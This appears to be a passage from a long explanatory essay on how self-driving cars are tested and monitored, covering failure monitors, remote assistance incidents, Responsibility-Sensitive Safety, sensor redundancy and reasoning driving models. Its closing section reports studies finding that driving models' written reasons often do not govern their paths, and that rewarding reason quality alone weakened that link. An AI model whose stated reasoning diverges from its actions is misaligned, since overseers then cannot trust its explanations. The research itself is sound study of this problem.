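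In a safety case, a company might claim that its car stays stopped while a school bus is loading. The evidence could include simulated encounters, and one assumption would be that no other behaviour overrides the stop. The company would then track every time a car moved while a bus's stop arm was out. A single such event would mean that part of the argument was wrong, even if nobody was hurt and the average injury rate stayed low. A reviewer who asked what could override a stop might have found the conflict in Waymo's August release before any car passed a bus.

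Waymo has a safety case and a process for testing each release against acceptance criteria, and it later uses its crash record to check both. The August 2025 release presumably went through some version of that process. Like a test library, a safety case can miss a hazard that its writers didn't think of. Its advantage is that outsiders can challenge its written assumptions, if the company lets them read it.

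### What each method can find

| Method | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on public roads | Rates of common harms, and some hazards that nobody imagined | Hazards too rare to occur before the software changes |
| Good-Turing estimation | How often new kinds of surprise will turn up | What they will be and how much harm they will do |
| Replay | A changed decision in a recorded scene | Errors that grow once the car leaves the recorded path |
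| Closed-loop scenario library | The return of a known failure | Scenes that nobody has added |
| Importance sampling and dense reinforcement learning | Rates of rare events that the traffic model can produce | Events outside the model |
| Failure search, including SPHINX | Unexpected weaknesses of a particular network | Failures that the search doesn't score, and their rate on real roads |
| Safety case | Unsupported assumptions and missing evidence | Hazards that neither writers nor reviewers thought of |

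Several of these methods could have found the school bus fault. If Waymo had recordings of school buses loading passengers, replaying them on the August release might well have revealed the fault, because the new software would have planned to move off while the stop arm was still out. A search that scored only collisions would have missed it, since Waymo knew of no collisions from the fault when it filed the recall. Driving on public roads did reveal it, but by then the software was in most of the fleet.

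Testing is harder when a work crew closes a lane using a layout no Waymo car has encountered. Engineers have no recording to replay, and a simulator will include the layout only if someone thinks of it or a search happens to assemble it from cones and parked lorries. Otherwise, the first test takes place on the road, and the outcome may depend on whether the car detects that the layout is unfamiliar.

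## Whether the car can tell when it needs help

A car that comes to an unfamiliar road closure can slow down, stop or ask a person for advice. Any of these may prevent harm even if the car's software can't interpret the cones, but the software first has to detect that it is in difficulty. Engineers look for signs of this in a neural network's confidence, disagreements between networks, the unfamiliarity of the input, and the values computed inside the network.

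### Confidence and calibration

The cheapest signal is the probability that a network already attaches to its output. This is useful only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c.

The network should be right about 90 percent of the objects it labels with 90 percent confidence. Engineers check this by sorting predictions into bands of confidence and counting the correct ones in each band. If the network is right about only 70 percent of the objects in its 90 percent band, they can rescale its scores until its confidence matches its accuracy.

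Good calibration on average can hide a rare failure. Suppose a network labels 1,000 objects with 99 percent confidence and gets 990 right, but five of its ten errors are the only horse-drawn carts in the set. The network is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level even though it mislabeled every cart. Rescaling also relies on data that resemble what the car will encounter, and a network can give high probabilities to objects unlike anything in its training data.

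A missed object is even harder to catch. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for object detectors, points out that a detector may produce no candidate detection at all for an object it overlooks. If it misses a pedestrian this way, the software has no low confidence score to act on.

### Disagreement between networks

Two networks trained separately may make different mistakes, so a disagreement between them suggests that at least one is wrong. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues tested this idea on the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. They trained their own steering network on recordings from Tesla cars and compared its steering angle with Autopilot's. The size of the disagreement over one second of driving predicted with 90.4 percent accuracy whether control would pass back to the driver in the next five seconds.

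That accuracy comes from a test with equal numbers of difficult and ordinary moments, but real driving is mostly ordinary. If the network were wrong about 9.6 percent of ordinary seconds, the driver would get about six false alarms a minute.

A more basic limit is that two networks can make the same mistake. In the researchers' experiment with photographs, one network mislabelled 25.2 percent of the images. If a person corrected every image on which a second network disagreed, 10.7 percent would still be wrong because both networks gave the same wrong answer. Disagreement missed about four in ten errors. Both networks had trained on the same images, and two driving networks that learn from the same fleet's recordings could likewise fail in the same situations.

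*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that checks both whether perception networks disagree and whether the scene is unfamiliar. Its developers have so far evaluated the two checks separately and only qualitatively.

### Tests for unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution test measures how far a scene lies from the training data. In one common version, engineers record a network's internal numbers z on training scenes and fit a probability distribution p(z) to them. The novelty score of a new scene is −log p(z), which is high when the scene's numbers are unusual compared with those from training.

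Unfamiliar scenes don't always cause errors, and familiar ones sometimes do. A disco ball on the pavement is unfamiliar but harmless, while networks often fail at ordinary junctions. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well novelty scores predict mistakes using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen frame with a mistake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The best novelty score reached 0.729 for a network that maps lanes from camera images. For VAD, an end-to-end planner, two novelty scores reached only 0.500 and 0.526.

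Training a monitor on the detector's actual failures can work better. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compared an object detector's internal numbers with those of a general-purpose vision network given the same photograph. They trained their monitor so that the two sets of numbers would match when the detector had found everyone in the picture and differ when it had missed somebody.

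The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in everyday photographs, and 84.5 percent of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The researchers had set the monitor to reject about 5 percent of the photographs in which the detector missed nobody. Three novelty tests at the same setting raised the detector's rate only to between 65 and 66 percent.

The monitor's advantage over the novelty tests nearly disappeared on unusual images, which included cartoons, sketches and bad weather. The detector found 34.2 percent of the people in the unusual images that the monitor accepted, compared with 32.8 percent in those that the best novelty test accepted. In rain, snow and fog, the conditions most relevant to driving, the detector found 71.4 percent of the people in images that the monitor had passed as safe, so it still missed more than a quarter of them.

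### SRP

An end-to-end driving network may hold useful evidence of danger that doesn't show in its planned path. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, built a small monitor, the Structured Representation Probe, to look for it. The networks they studied keep separate strings of numbers for each nearby road user, for the car's own movement and plan, and for each piece of the road. SRP multiplies every string by learned weights to get a risk score ℓ, and then combines the N scores:

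g = τ log((1/N) Σ e^(ℓ_n/τ)).

The formula keeps many harmless vehicles from diluting the score of one dangerous vehicle. If one string scores 6 and 99 others score 0, the plain average is 0.06, but the formula with τ = 1 gives about 1.6.

To train and test SRP, the researchers ran three published driving networks on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. They recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route, and labelled every frame in the two seconds up to such a failure as dangerous. They trained SRP on 132 of the routes, chose its settings using another 44, and tested it on the remaining 44. They did not change the driving networks.

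On a network called DriveTransformer, SRP had a ROC-AUC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for temporal consistency, a method that detects sudden changes in the car's plans and controls. SRP also scored higher on the other two networks.

Part of that gap exists because SRP was trained on examples of failure and the comparison method was not. When the researchers trained a version of temporal consistency on failures too, it reached 0.791. But in a more realistic test, with alarm thresholds fixed in advance, temporal consistency warned of 60 percent of DriveTransformer's failures, while SRP warned of 44 percent and raised slightly more false alarms. SRP caught more failures on the other two networks.

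It is also unclear whether a monitor needs access to a network's internal numbers. In Advani and colleagues' tests on VAD, a monitor that used these numbers scored 0.868 at predicting large departures from the human driver's path. A monitor that used only the car's motion, navigation command and planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal numbers did not measurably improve its score. These tests used recorded drives, so they don't directly contradict the SRP results.

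Advani and colleagues also found that a high score can be misleading, because a monitor can apparently earn one by recognizing that the car is turning. When the errors to detect were planned paths that headed in the wrong direction, the navigation command alone scored 0.795, since these errors happen mostly in turns. Within sharp turns, every monitor did little better than guessing.

### False alarms when failures are rare

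ROC-AUC compares one bad frame with one good frame, so it stays the same however rare the bad frames are. The number of false alarms does not. In the main test on DriveTransformer, SRP flagged 30 percent of the dangerous frames and 5 percent of the ordinary ones. If a share π of all frames is dangerous, the share of flags that are correct is

0.30π / (0.30π + 0.05(1 − π)).

Roughly 8 percent of frames in the simulator were dangerous, judging by the results of a monitor that did no better than chance. About a third of SRP's flags were therefore correct.

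Suppose a car on real roads makes one serious mistake in 10,000 miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that distance takes 400 hours, or 1.44 million seconds, and only two of those seconds count as dangerous. With the same error rates, SRP would correctly flag 0.6 seconds and wrongly flag 72,000. Its ROC-AUC would still be 0.833, despite 120,000 false flags for each true one.

Flagged frames come in runs, so there would be fewer separate alarms than flagged frames. If each false alarm lasted two seconds, the car would raise 36,000 of them, or 3.6 per mile. To have only one wrong flag for each correct one, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about one frame in 2.4 million without missing more dangerous frames.

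A car could not practically stop or call a person 3.6 times a mile. It could perhaps ease off the accelerator that often, because slowing slightly for a false alarm does little harm. The monitor would be more useful for choosing recordings to train on, since the 5 percent of a drive it flags would contain 30 percent of the drive's dangerous frames.

When SRP did warn of a DriveTransformer failure, the warning came an average of about 1.4 seconds ahead, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 19 metres. That may be enough time for automatic braking, but not for consulting anyone.

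### CW-Net

Some researchers have tried instead to show a person what a planner is responding to. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) presented a method from MIT and Motional called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. The final paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

CW-Net sits in the middle of a learned planner and translates the planner's internal numbers into concepts such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use those concepts to choose a path, so the explanation on the display is part of the calculation rather than added afterwards. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes.

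*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test of CW-Net in a Motional car with a safety driver. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.

The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but CW-Net showed that a backup system had braked after the planner chose a path that would have caused a collision. The driver had assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, and became more careful around the cyclist after seeing that it wasn't. A record of successful stops would not have revealed the problem.

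These are a few cases with an older, experimental planner that had known gaps, and Tomov works for Motional. A larger online study found that the explanations helped people predict what a car would do. But an explanation can accurately describe what the planner is responding to and still be wrong about the road, as with the stopped vehicle that didn't exist. CW-Net also needs someone who can read the display and act on it, and a driverless taxi has no such person on board. Engineers could perhaps automate part of the check, for instance by raising an alarm when the car's sensors detect a cyclist ahead but the planner's concepts don't include one.

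### What remote assistance requires

A driverless car that detects a problem can ask a remote agent for help. Koopman argues that this help is essential to the safety of today's robotaxis, and that it works only under four conditions. The car has to ask when it needs help, the agent has to understand the scene, the agent has to have enough time and the means to resolve the problem, and the agent's answer has to be right. If each condition held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 4 percent of the situations that needed help would still go wrong.

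Whether a car requests help depends on the signals described above. Waymo says its agents respond to specific requests from a car's software and do not continuously watch any car. A car that misreads a scene with high confidence therefore sends no request, and no agent steps in to advise it.

Koopman estimates that an agent can take tens of seconds to understand the scene, because the live picture may leave out important information. It may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether a person lying in the road tripped or was struck.

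The connection adds a further delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that provided figures. Waymo's average is 150 milliseconds for its American agents and 250 for those in the Philippines. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay would matter a great deal if agents steered the cars, but when they give advice, it is short compared with the time they need to understand the scene.

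Remote assistance therefore can't prevent a collision that is a second or two away, and the car has to be safe while it waits for help. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that SAE's definition of remote assistance applies "when the ADS [automated driving system] encounters a situation it cannot manage", and argues that such a situation may already carry an unreasonable risk.

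Outsiders can't judge how much the cars depend on this help. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars receive it.

### The wrong answer in Austin

A good test of these conditions came in Austin on January 12, 2026, when a Waymo car passed a loading school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The empty car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. According to the NTSB, three other cars then drove past the bus, and the Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past before the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms and the car behind followed, but there was no crash.

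The car asked for help, which is the step companies find hardest to guarantee. It had stopped first, so there was no emergency and the agent had time to answer. The agent answered "No", which was wrong. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't say what the agent could see or why he or she gave that answer, so it is unknown whether the agent understood the scene.

The question may have been confusing because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean either that it was some other vehicle or that its lights were off. The passing cars could also have made it seem that traffic was free to move. There is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

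In his report, Markey asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems likely to be the main cause. Waymo's agents without US licences work overseas, and a delay of a fraction of a second makes little difference to a picture of a parked bus.

The report notes that all seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software has followed such advice. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has clearly detected, such as a wall. But if it asks for help because it can't tell whether the lights are flashing, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman makes the same argument about a car that asks whether a traffic light is red.

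Waymo could reduce the harm from wrong answers by accepting a "Yes" from one agent but requiring a second agent to confirm a "No". A wrong "Yes" would make the car wait needlessly behind a bus for a minute, while a wrong "No" could let it pass a bus that is loading and kill a child. If each agent were wrong once in 100 answers, two independent agents would both be wrong once in 10,000. The real gain would be smaller, because both agents would be looking at the same video and could make the same mistake.

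### The San Francisco power cut

A fleet can fail to meet Koopman's conditions even when a single car would meet them all. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

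The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a less favorable account of the same day. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and in at least 63 cases people had to retrieve them by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

A queue can form quickly when many cars ask for help at once. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, so the agents can give 140 a minute. If every car asks once an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute on average, and the agents are idle most of the time. If 1,500 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits almost 11 minutes and may need help again at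 the next junction.

Staffing for average demand works only if cars run into trouble independently. A power cut, a flood or an earthquake gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. Stalled cars can also make the problem worse for each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

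Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, because the software determines how often the cars request help. Waymo said that its confirmation rules dated from its early, more cautious deployment, and that an update would give cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions, which is reasonable only if the cars are nearly always right at dark signals.

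### Why stopping is not always safe

When help doesn't come, a driverless car normally enters what engineers call a minimal risk condition. It slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. This makes sense for a car with a failed sensor on a quiet street, since a stationary car can't run into anyone.

Other people can still run into a stopped car, or need the space it occupies. A driver at 65 miles per hour reaches a car stopped 100 metres ahead in about 3.4 seconds. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of harm from stopped driverless cars. In Austin, one car blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting until emergency workers moved the car. During severe weather in the same city, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

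Moving to a better place can be dangerous too. In another case from the collection, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a driverless car then dragged the pedestrian along the road. The car should have stayed where it was. A rule to always stop at once or to always clear the lane will be wrong in some situations, so choosing the fallback requires the same kind of judgment that the car was already having trouble with.

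The collection contains only incidents that became public, so it gives no rates and can't show whether stopping does more harm than good overall. Stopping probably doesn't, but the incidents show that companies can't count every stop as a safe outcome.

Getting a stopped car moving again is a further problem, and a remote operator has to do it. *Automated vehicles* (2026) finds that regulations set detailed requirements for the operator's qualifications but describe the situation and the necessary actions only in general terms.

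### Drivers as the fallback

With driver assistance, the person who has to help is already in the car, with a view of the road and a brake pedal, so there is no queue or connection delay. But the driver often has to notice the error without any warning, a problem researchers call silent failure.

In a 2015 simulator experiment by Mok, Johns and colleagues, cited in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), the automation switched off without advance warning two, five or eight seconds before the car reached a hazard. Few drivers given two seconds got past the hazard safely, but most given five or eight did. The experiment had only 27 participants, and a simulator can't reproduce months of routine use. Still, the result suggests that an alarm 1.4 seconds ahead, like SRP's, would come too late for most drivers. Tesla drivers got little or no warning in the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

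Drivers may also have stopped paying attention. The NTSB investigated a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing the road. During the 37 minutes of the trip that Autopilot was on, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. This is an imperfect measure of attention, since a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel. Uber's operator in Tempe was distracted even though her job was to watch the road.

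People catch many errors. Fridman and colleagues' data from early Autopilot contain 6,500 occasions when control passed back to the driver. But early Autopilot needed help often, which gave its drivers regular practice and good reason to stay alert. If a better system needs help once every 1,000 miles, a driver averaging 30 miles per hour will supervise it for about 33 hours between interventions, and will then have a few seconds to respond.

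## Whether rules, extra sensors and slower reasoning catch the errors

People with only seconds to respond can't be the main protection against a bad plan, so engineers also build backups into the car. One kind checks the learned planner's path against written limits. Another adds sensors that work on different physical principles. A more recent kind has a large model describe the scene in words before the car acts.

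### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known written limits come from Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. RSS aims only for the car never to cause a crash, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car surrounded by traffic, for example, can't escape a neighbour that swerves into it. The five rules of RSS are to avoid hitting anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something that others give, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

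For the first rule, RSS calculates the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B), or zero if this is negative.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. While it responds, the rear car might accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B or less. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance.

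Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second. For illustration, the rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during a half-second response time, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 7.1 metres while it responds and 27.8 while it brakes. The front car covers 11.2 metres before it stops, so the safe gap is about 24 metres.

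The proof that this works is short. Two cars can't collide unless the gap between them first falls below d. The formula defines d so that the rear car still has just enough room to stop at that moment, so a car that starts its response then never hits the one in front. The car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, which takes little computation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

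The guarantee depends on the assumed values. If the front car hits a wall, it slows down far faster than B allows, and the car behind may hit it. Setting B to infinity would remove this risk, but the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the safe gap in the example would grow to 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to choose the values.

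The formula also takes the front car's speed as given, so the proof applies only when that speed is correct. If the perception network reports that a stopped lorry is moving at 30 miles per hour, RSS will require a gap of 24 metres when it should require 35.

### The monitor's own model of the world

A runtime monitor is software that checks plans while the car is moving and substitutes a safer action when a plan breaks a limit. Czarnecki describes a general design in which a fast learned system drives, and a mainly rule-based system watches it and can take over with a fallback such as stopping at the roadside. RSS could supply some of the rules. This design is appealing because engineers can read and test a rule-based program and sometimes prove things about it. Czarnecki leaves open how to make the rules complete enough.

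Another difficulty is where the monitor gets its information. Jha, Rushby and Shankar point out in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (2020) that a monitor can only judge a plan against a model of the world, meaning a description of where the road, vehicles and people are. They see problems with each way of providing this model.

A monitor that builds its own crude model of the scene, for instance from radar and lane markings, may miss the reason for a manoeuvre. If the main system crosses a lane line to give a cyclist more room, a lane-keeping monitor might steer the car back towards the cyclist. A monitor that uses the main system's model would have the context, but that model would contain the same errors. A second detailed model built with conventional software would probably produce false alarms, because conventional software interprets scenes less accurately. Using another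 neural network raises the original problem of whether a network can be trusted, and the second network will probably have had less development and testing.

In the Tempe crash, a monitor that relied on the Uber software's mistaken description of Elaine Herzberg might have approved the car's path. Volvo's emergency braking used its own sensing and avoided her in most simulations, but Uber's system had disabled it. So even a crude monitor can be valuable when the danger is simple and the main system is badly wrong. Jha and colleagues endorse independent monitors for this kind of last-second protection and for checking that a car is within its operating domain.

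For everything else, the proposal is to make the shared model more trustworthy. The car would use its model to predict each sensor's next reading. If the actual reading differed slightly from the prediction, the car would make a small update. A large difference would mean that either the reading was wrong or something had changed, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and further software would work out which. An object that the model classified as stationary but kept moving across the road would have produced repeated large differences. The proposal is conceptual, with no mathematics or case study, so it is unclear how well it would work in traffic.

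Waymo's checking layer didn't stop its cars from passing school buses that were loading students or entering closed freeway lanes. It is unclear from the public record whether the layer lacked a suitable rule or had the right rule but received a wrong description of the scene.

### DriveSafer

A check can also help choose a better path instead of only rejecting a bad one. Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, tried this with DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner that scores well on the NAVSIM benchmark, which rates planned paths for safety, progress and comfort. They counted a score of zero as a catastrophic failure. A plan scores zero if the car would hit a moving object such as a vehicle or pedestrian, leave the drivable area, or head in clearly the wrong direction, for example by going straight when it should turn right.

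DriveSafer changes the planner in two ways. During training, it adds penalties for leaving the drivable area, passing too close to other road users and driving jerkily. When the trained planner proposes a path, DriveSafer generates close variants, with the heading or speed changed by 5 percent or the path shifted sideways by less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all the candidates using a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest.

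Catastrophic failures fell 48 percent, from 653 to 340 in 12,146 scenes. Nearly all of the improvement seems to have come from keeping the car on the road. Plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the benchmark's collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3.

The difference fits Jha and colleagues' argument. A map is a separate source of information about where the road is, so it can reveal the planner's mistakes. DriveSafer relies on a network's prediction of where a person will go in order to avoid them, and a wrong prediction can cause the planner and the check to fail together.

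The map is also a weakness, because DriveSafer assumes that it is correct and that the car's position on it is accurate to within a lane. If a road crew moves the lanes overnight, the map is no longer correct. The other vehicles in NAVSIM don't react to the car, and Sural and Rajkumar have not yet tested the method on a real car. In NAVSIM, about one scene in 36 still ended in a catastrophic failure.

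### Why sensor failures don't simply multiply

Different sensors work poorly in different conditions. Cameras lose detail in darkness, glare and fog. Lidar works at night because it emits its own light, but rain, fog and spray scatter its pulses. Radar works in all of these conditions, but its low resolution can make a stopped car hard to tell from a metal sign beside the road.

If three sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian one time in a billion. Such independence could also make testing much easier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of no more than one death per billion hours of driving and call for at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. Two independent subsystems could together roughly meet that target if each failed once in 32,000 hours. Showing this failure rate would take about 95,000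 failure-free hours by the 3/F rule used for test mileage, compared with three billion for testing the target directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that on the order of 100,000 hours of data would be needed.

A shared cause removes most of that benefit. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 appears when freezing slush has built up on the car, and each sensor then misses 9 percent of pedestrians. In other conditions, each misses one in 10,000. Each sensor's overall rate is still about one in 1,000, but the chance that all three miss the same pedestrian is now

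0.01 × 0.09³ + 0.99 × 0.0001³ ≈ 0.0000073,

or about one in 137,000. That is 7,300 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests, even though the sensors still fail independently of each other within each kind of weather.

Software can be a shared cause too. If the network that combines the readings discards one pedestrian in 100,000, the car will miss at least that many, however many sensors it has. Jha and colleagues see no reason to expect several networks given the same images to fail independently. They think it plausible that different kinds of sensor fail independently, but they don't measure whether they do.

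One account presents the Tempe crash as a failure to combine sensors properly, in which the software preferred first one sensor system and then another. Its timeline supports this only in part. Radar supplied the first label for Herzberg, and lidar supplied every later label it lists. Most of the changes therefore came from how the software interpreted lidar data. A second kind of sensor helps only if the software gives it enough weight at the right moment.

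Choosing that weight means trading missed obstacles against false alarms. Suppose two independent sensors each miss one real obstacle in 100 and each report a false one in 1,000 empty scenes. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses one real obstacle in 10,000 but brakes needlessly in about two of every 1,000 empty scenes. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes needlessly in one empty scene in a million but misses about one real obstacle in 50.

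### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long argued that a good enough network should be able to drive from camera video alone, because people drive by sight and road designers make signs, signals and markings to be seen. He has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to select which sensor to rely on when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras. Cameras are cheap, too, so a company can put them in millions of cars and learn from the recordings.

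Disagreement between sensors is a real problem, as the trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms shows, but removing the second sensor leaves the first one's errors in place and removes a possible warning of them. The comparison with human drivers is an even weaker argument for removing it, because people also crash in fog and low sun, and a car doesn't have to share that limitation.

Waymo says that visibility was far better when it trained its models with cameras, lidar and radar together than when it left any of them out. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company's head start.

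NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility is more independent evidence. Tesla's software had to determine from the camera images themselves whether the view was clear enough, and radar might have detected the vehicle ahead. But the investigation has no comparison group of similar cars with radar or lidar, so it doesn't show how many such crashes extra sensors would prevent.

Extra sensors do much less to catch errors of judgment. Cruise's car had lidar and still hit the bus, and no sensor can determine what a worker's paddle means. The strongest argument for radar and lidar is that they make a car less likely to miss an object completely.

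### Models that reason in words

Vision-language-action models are meant to reduce errors of judgment. They take in video, write a short description or explanation, and then produce a path. Their developers hope that general knowledge from pictures and text will help in scenes that are rare in driving data.

Nvidia's Alpamayo is a prominent example of a driving model that writes out its reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how each reason links something in the scene to a driving decision, such as yielding to a car that reached a junction first. A separate part of the model then uses the reason and the camera images to generate a path for about the next six seconds. Nvidia trained the model first on ordinary driving, then on 700,000 video clips labelled with such reasons.

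On difficult recorded scenes, the model's planned path was about 12 percent closer to the human driver's than that of a similar model trained without reasons. Nvidia then ran 75 hard scenes of 20 seconds each in simulation. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11 percent of scenes (about 8), down from 17 percent (about 13). Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent, a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error. The average distance between close encounters for which the car was to blame was nearly the same, at 0.86 kilometres without reasoning and 0.87 with it. The simulations are encouraging evidence that reasoning helps the car stay on the road, but they provide very little evidence on whether it helps the car avoid other people.

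Reasoning also takes time. Alpamayo-R1 needed 99 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics card when it generated reasoning text, and 29 when it did not. A car at 30 miles per hour travels just under a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds, which was enough time for only 40 tokens, or about 30 words. Generating 400 tokens at the same rate would take 0.7 seconds, in which the car would travel more than nine metres.

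Waymo avoids this delay by leaving real-time control to its fast component. The company also says that vision-language models don't have enough spatial awareness on their own. The full models are too large to run in the car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. Waymo doesn't say in its descriptions how often the slow component changes a decision, or how often those changes are right.

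Waymo's August 2026 account cites a police officer's hand signals as a scene where such a model helps. Three months later, the company issued its hand-signal recall. The cars had recognized the order to stop but apparently lost it once they couldn't see the officer. Interpreting a scene correctly is of limited use if the software doesn't retain the result.

Academic researchers are working on similar designs. *Autonomous Driving System based on Dual Process Theory and Deliberate Practice Theory*, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2026, presents a system called CogniDrive. Its design draws on theories of fast and slow thinking and of how people improve through focused practice, and it uses a large language model to reason about the context of a scene. Its stated goals include recognizing hazards and handling unusual cases after few examples.

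### Whether the stated reasons drive the car

A written reason is useful as a safety check only if it is connected to what the car does. In some designs, the model produces the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path doesn't depend on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that the text may then be a plausible story made up afterwards. Training on reasons could still improve such a model's driving, but nobody could rely on the reasons to explain how it drives.

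Training a driving model to give better reasons can make its paths match those reasons less. When Nvidia's researchers rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 only for good reasoning, an automated grader's score for the reasons rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the agreement between reasons and paths fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 0.85. The rate of close encounters fell most, from 6.2 to 3.7 percent, when they also rewarded safe paths directly.

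To test for a causal link, one can change the text and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. For example, they replaced "nudge left" with "nudge right" and left the camera images unchanged. They subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing the text, then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

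For Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, changing the meaning of the text moved the path 14 to 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more to deleting the text or replacing it with filler than to most changes in its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasons with the paths that followed. When Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason included a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less than half. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202. The test may be unfair to Alpamayo, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it was pointing. But if Alpamayo's reasons reliably matched its steering, the "left" and "right" paths should have differed clearly on average. Their typical end points were only a centimetre apart.

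*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger link between reasoning and driving in the CARLA simulator. The researchers put Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road and replaced its reasoning with text about a car that wasn't there. After 5.9 seconds, Alpamayo had travelled 20 metres less than usual. ORION also slowed down when given text from a moment when it had braked, but it slowed just as much when the researchers shuffled the words. Repeating the word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much.

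Both studies found that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5's path and has little consistent effect on ORION's, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their Alpamayo result as an upper limit, because the model had trained on real video and the simulated images were unfamiliar. The road was also empty, so little in the images conflicted with the text.

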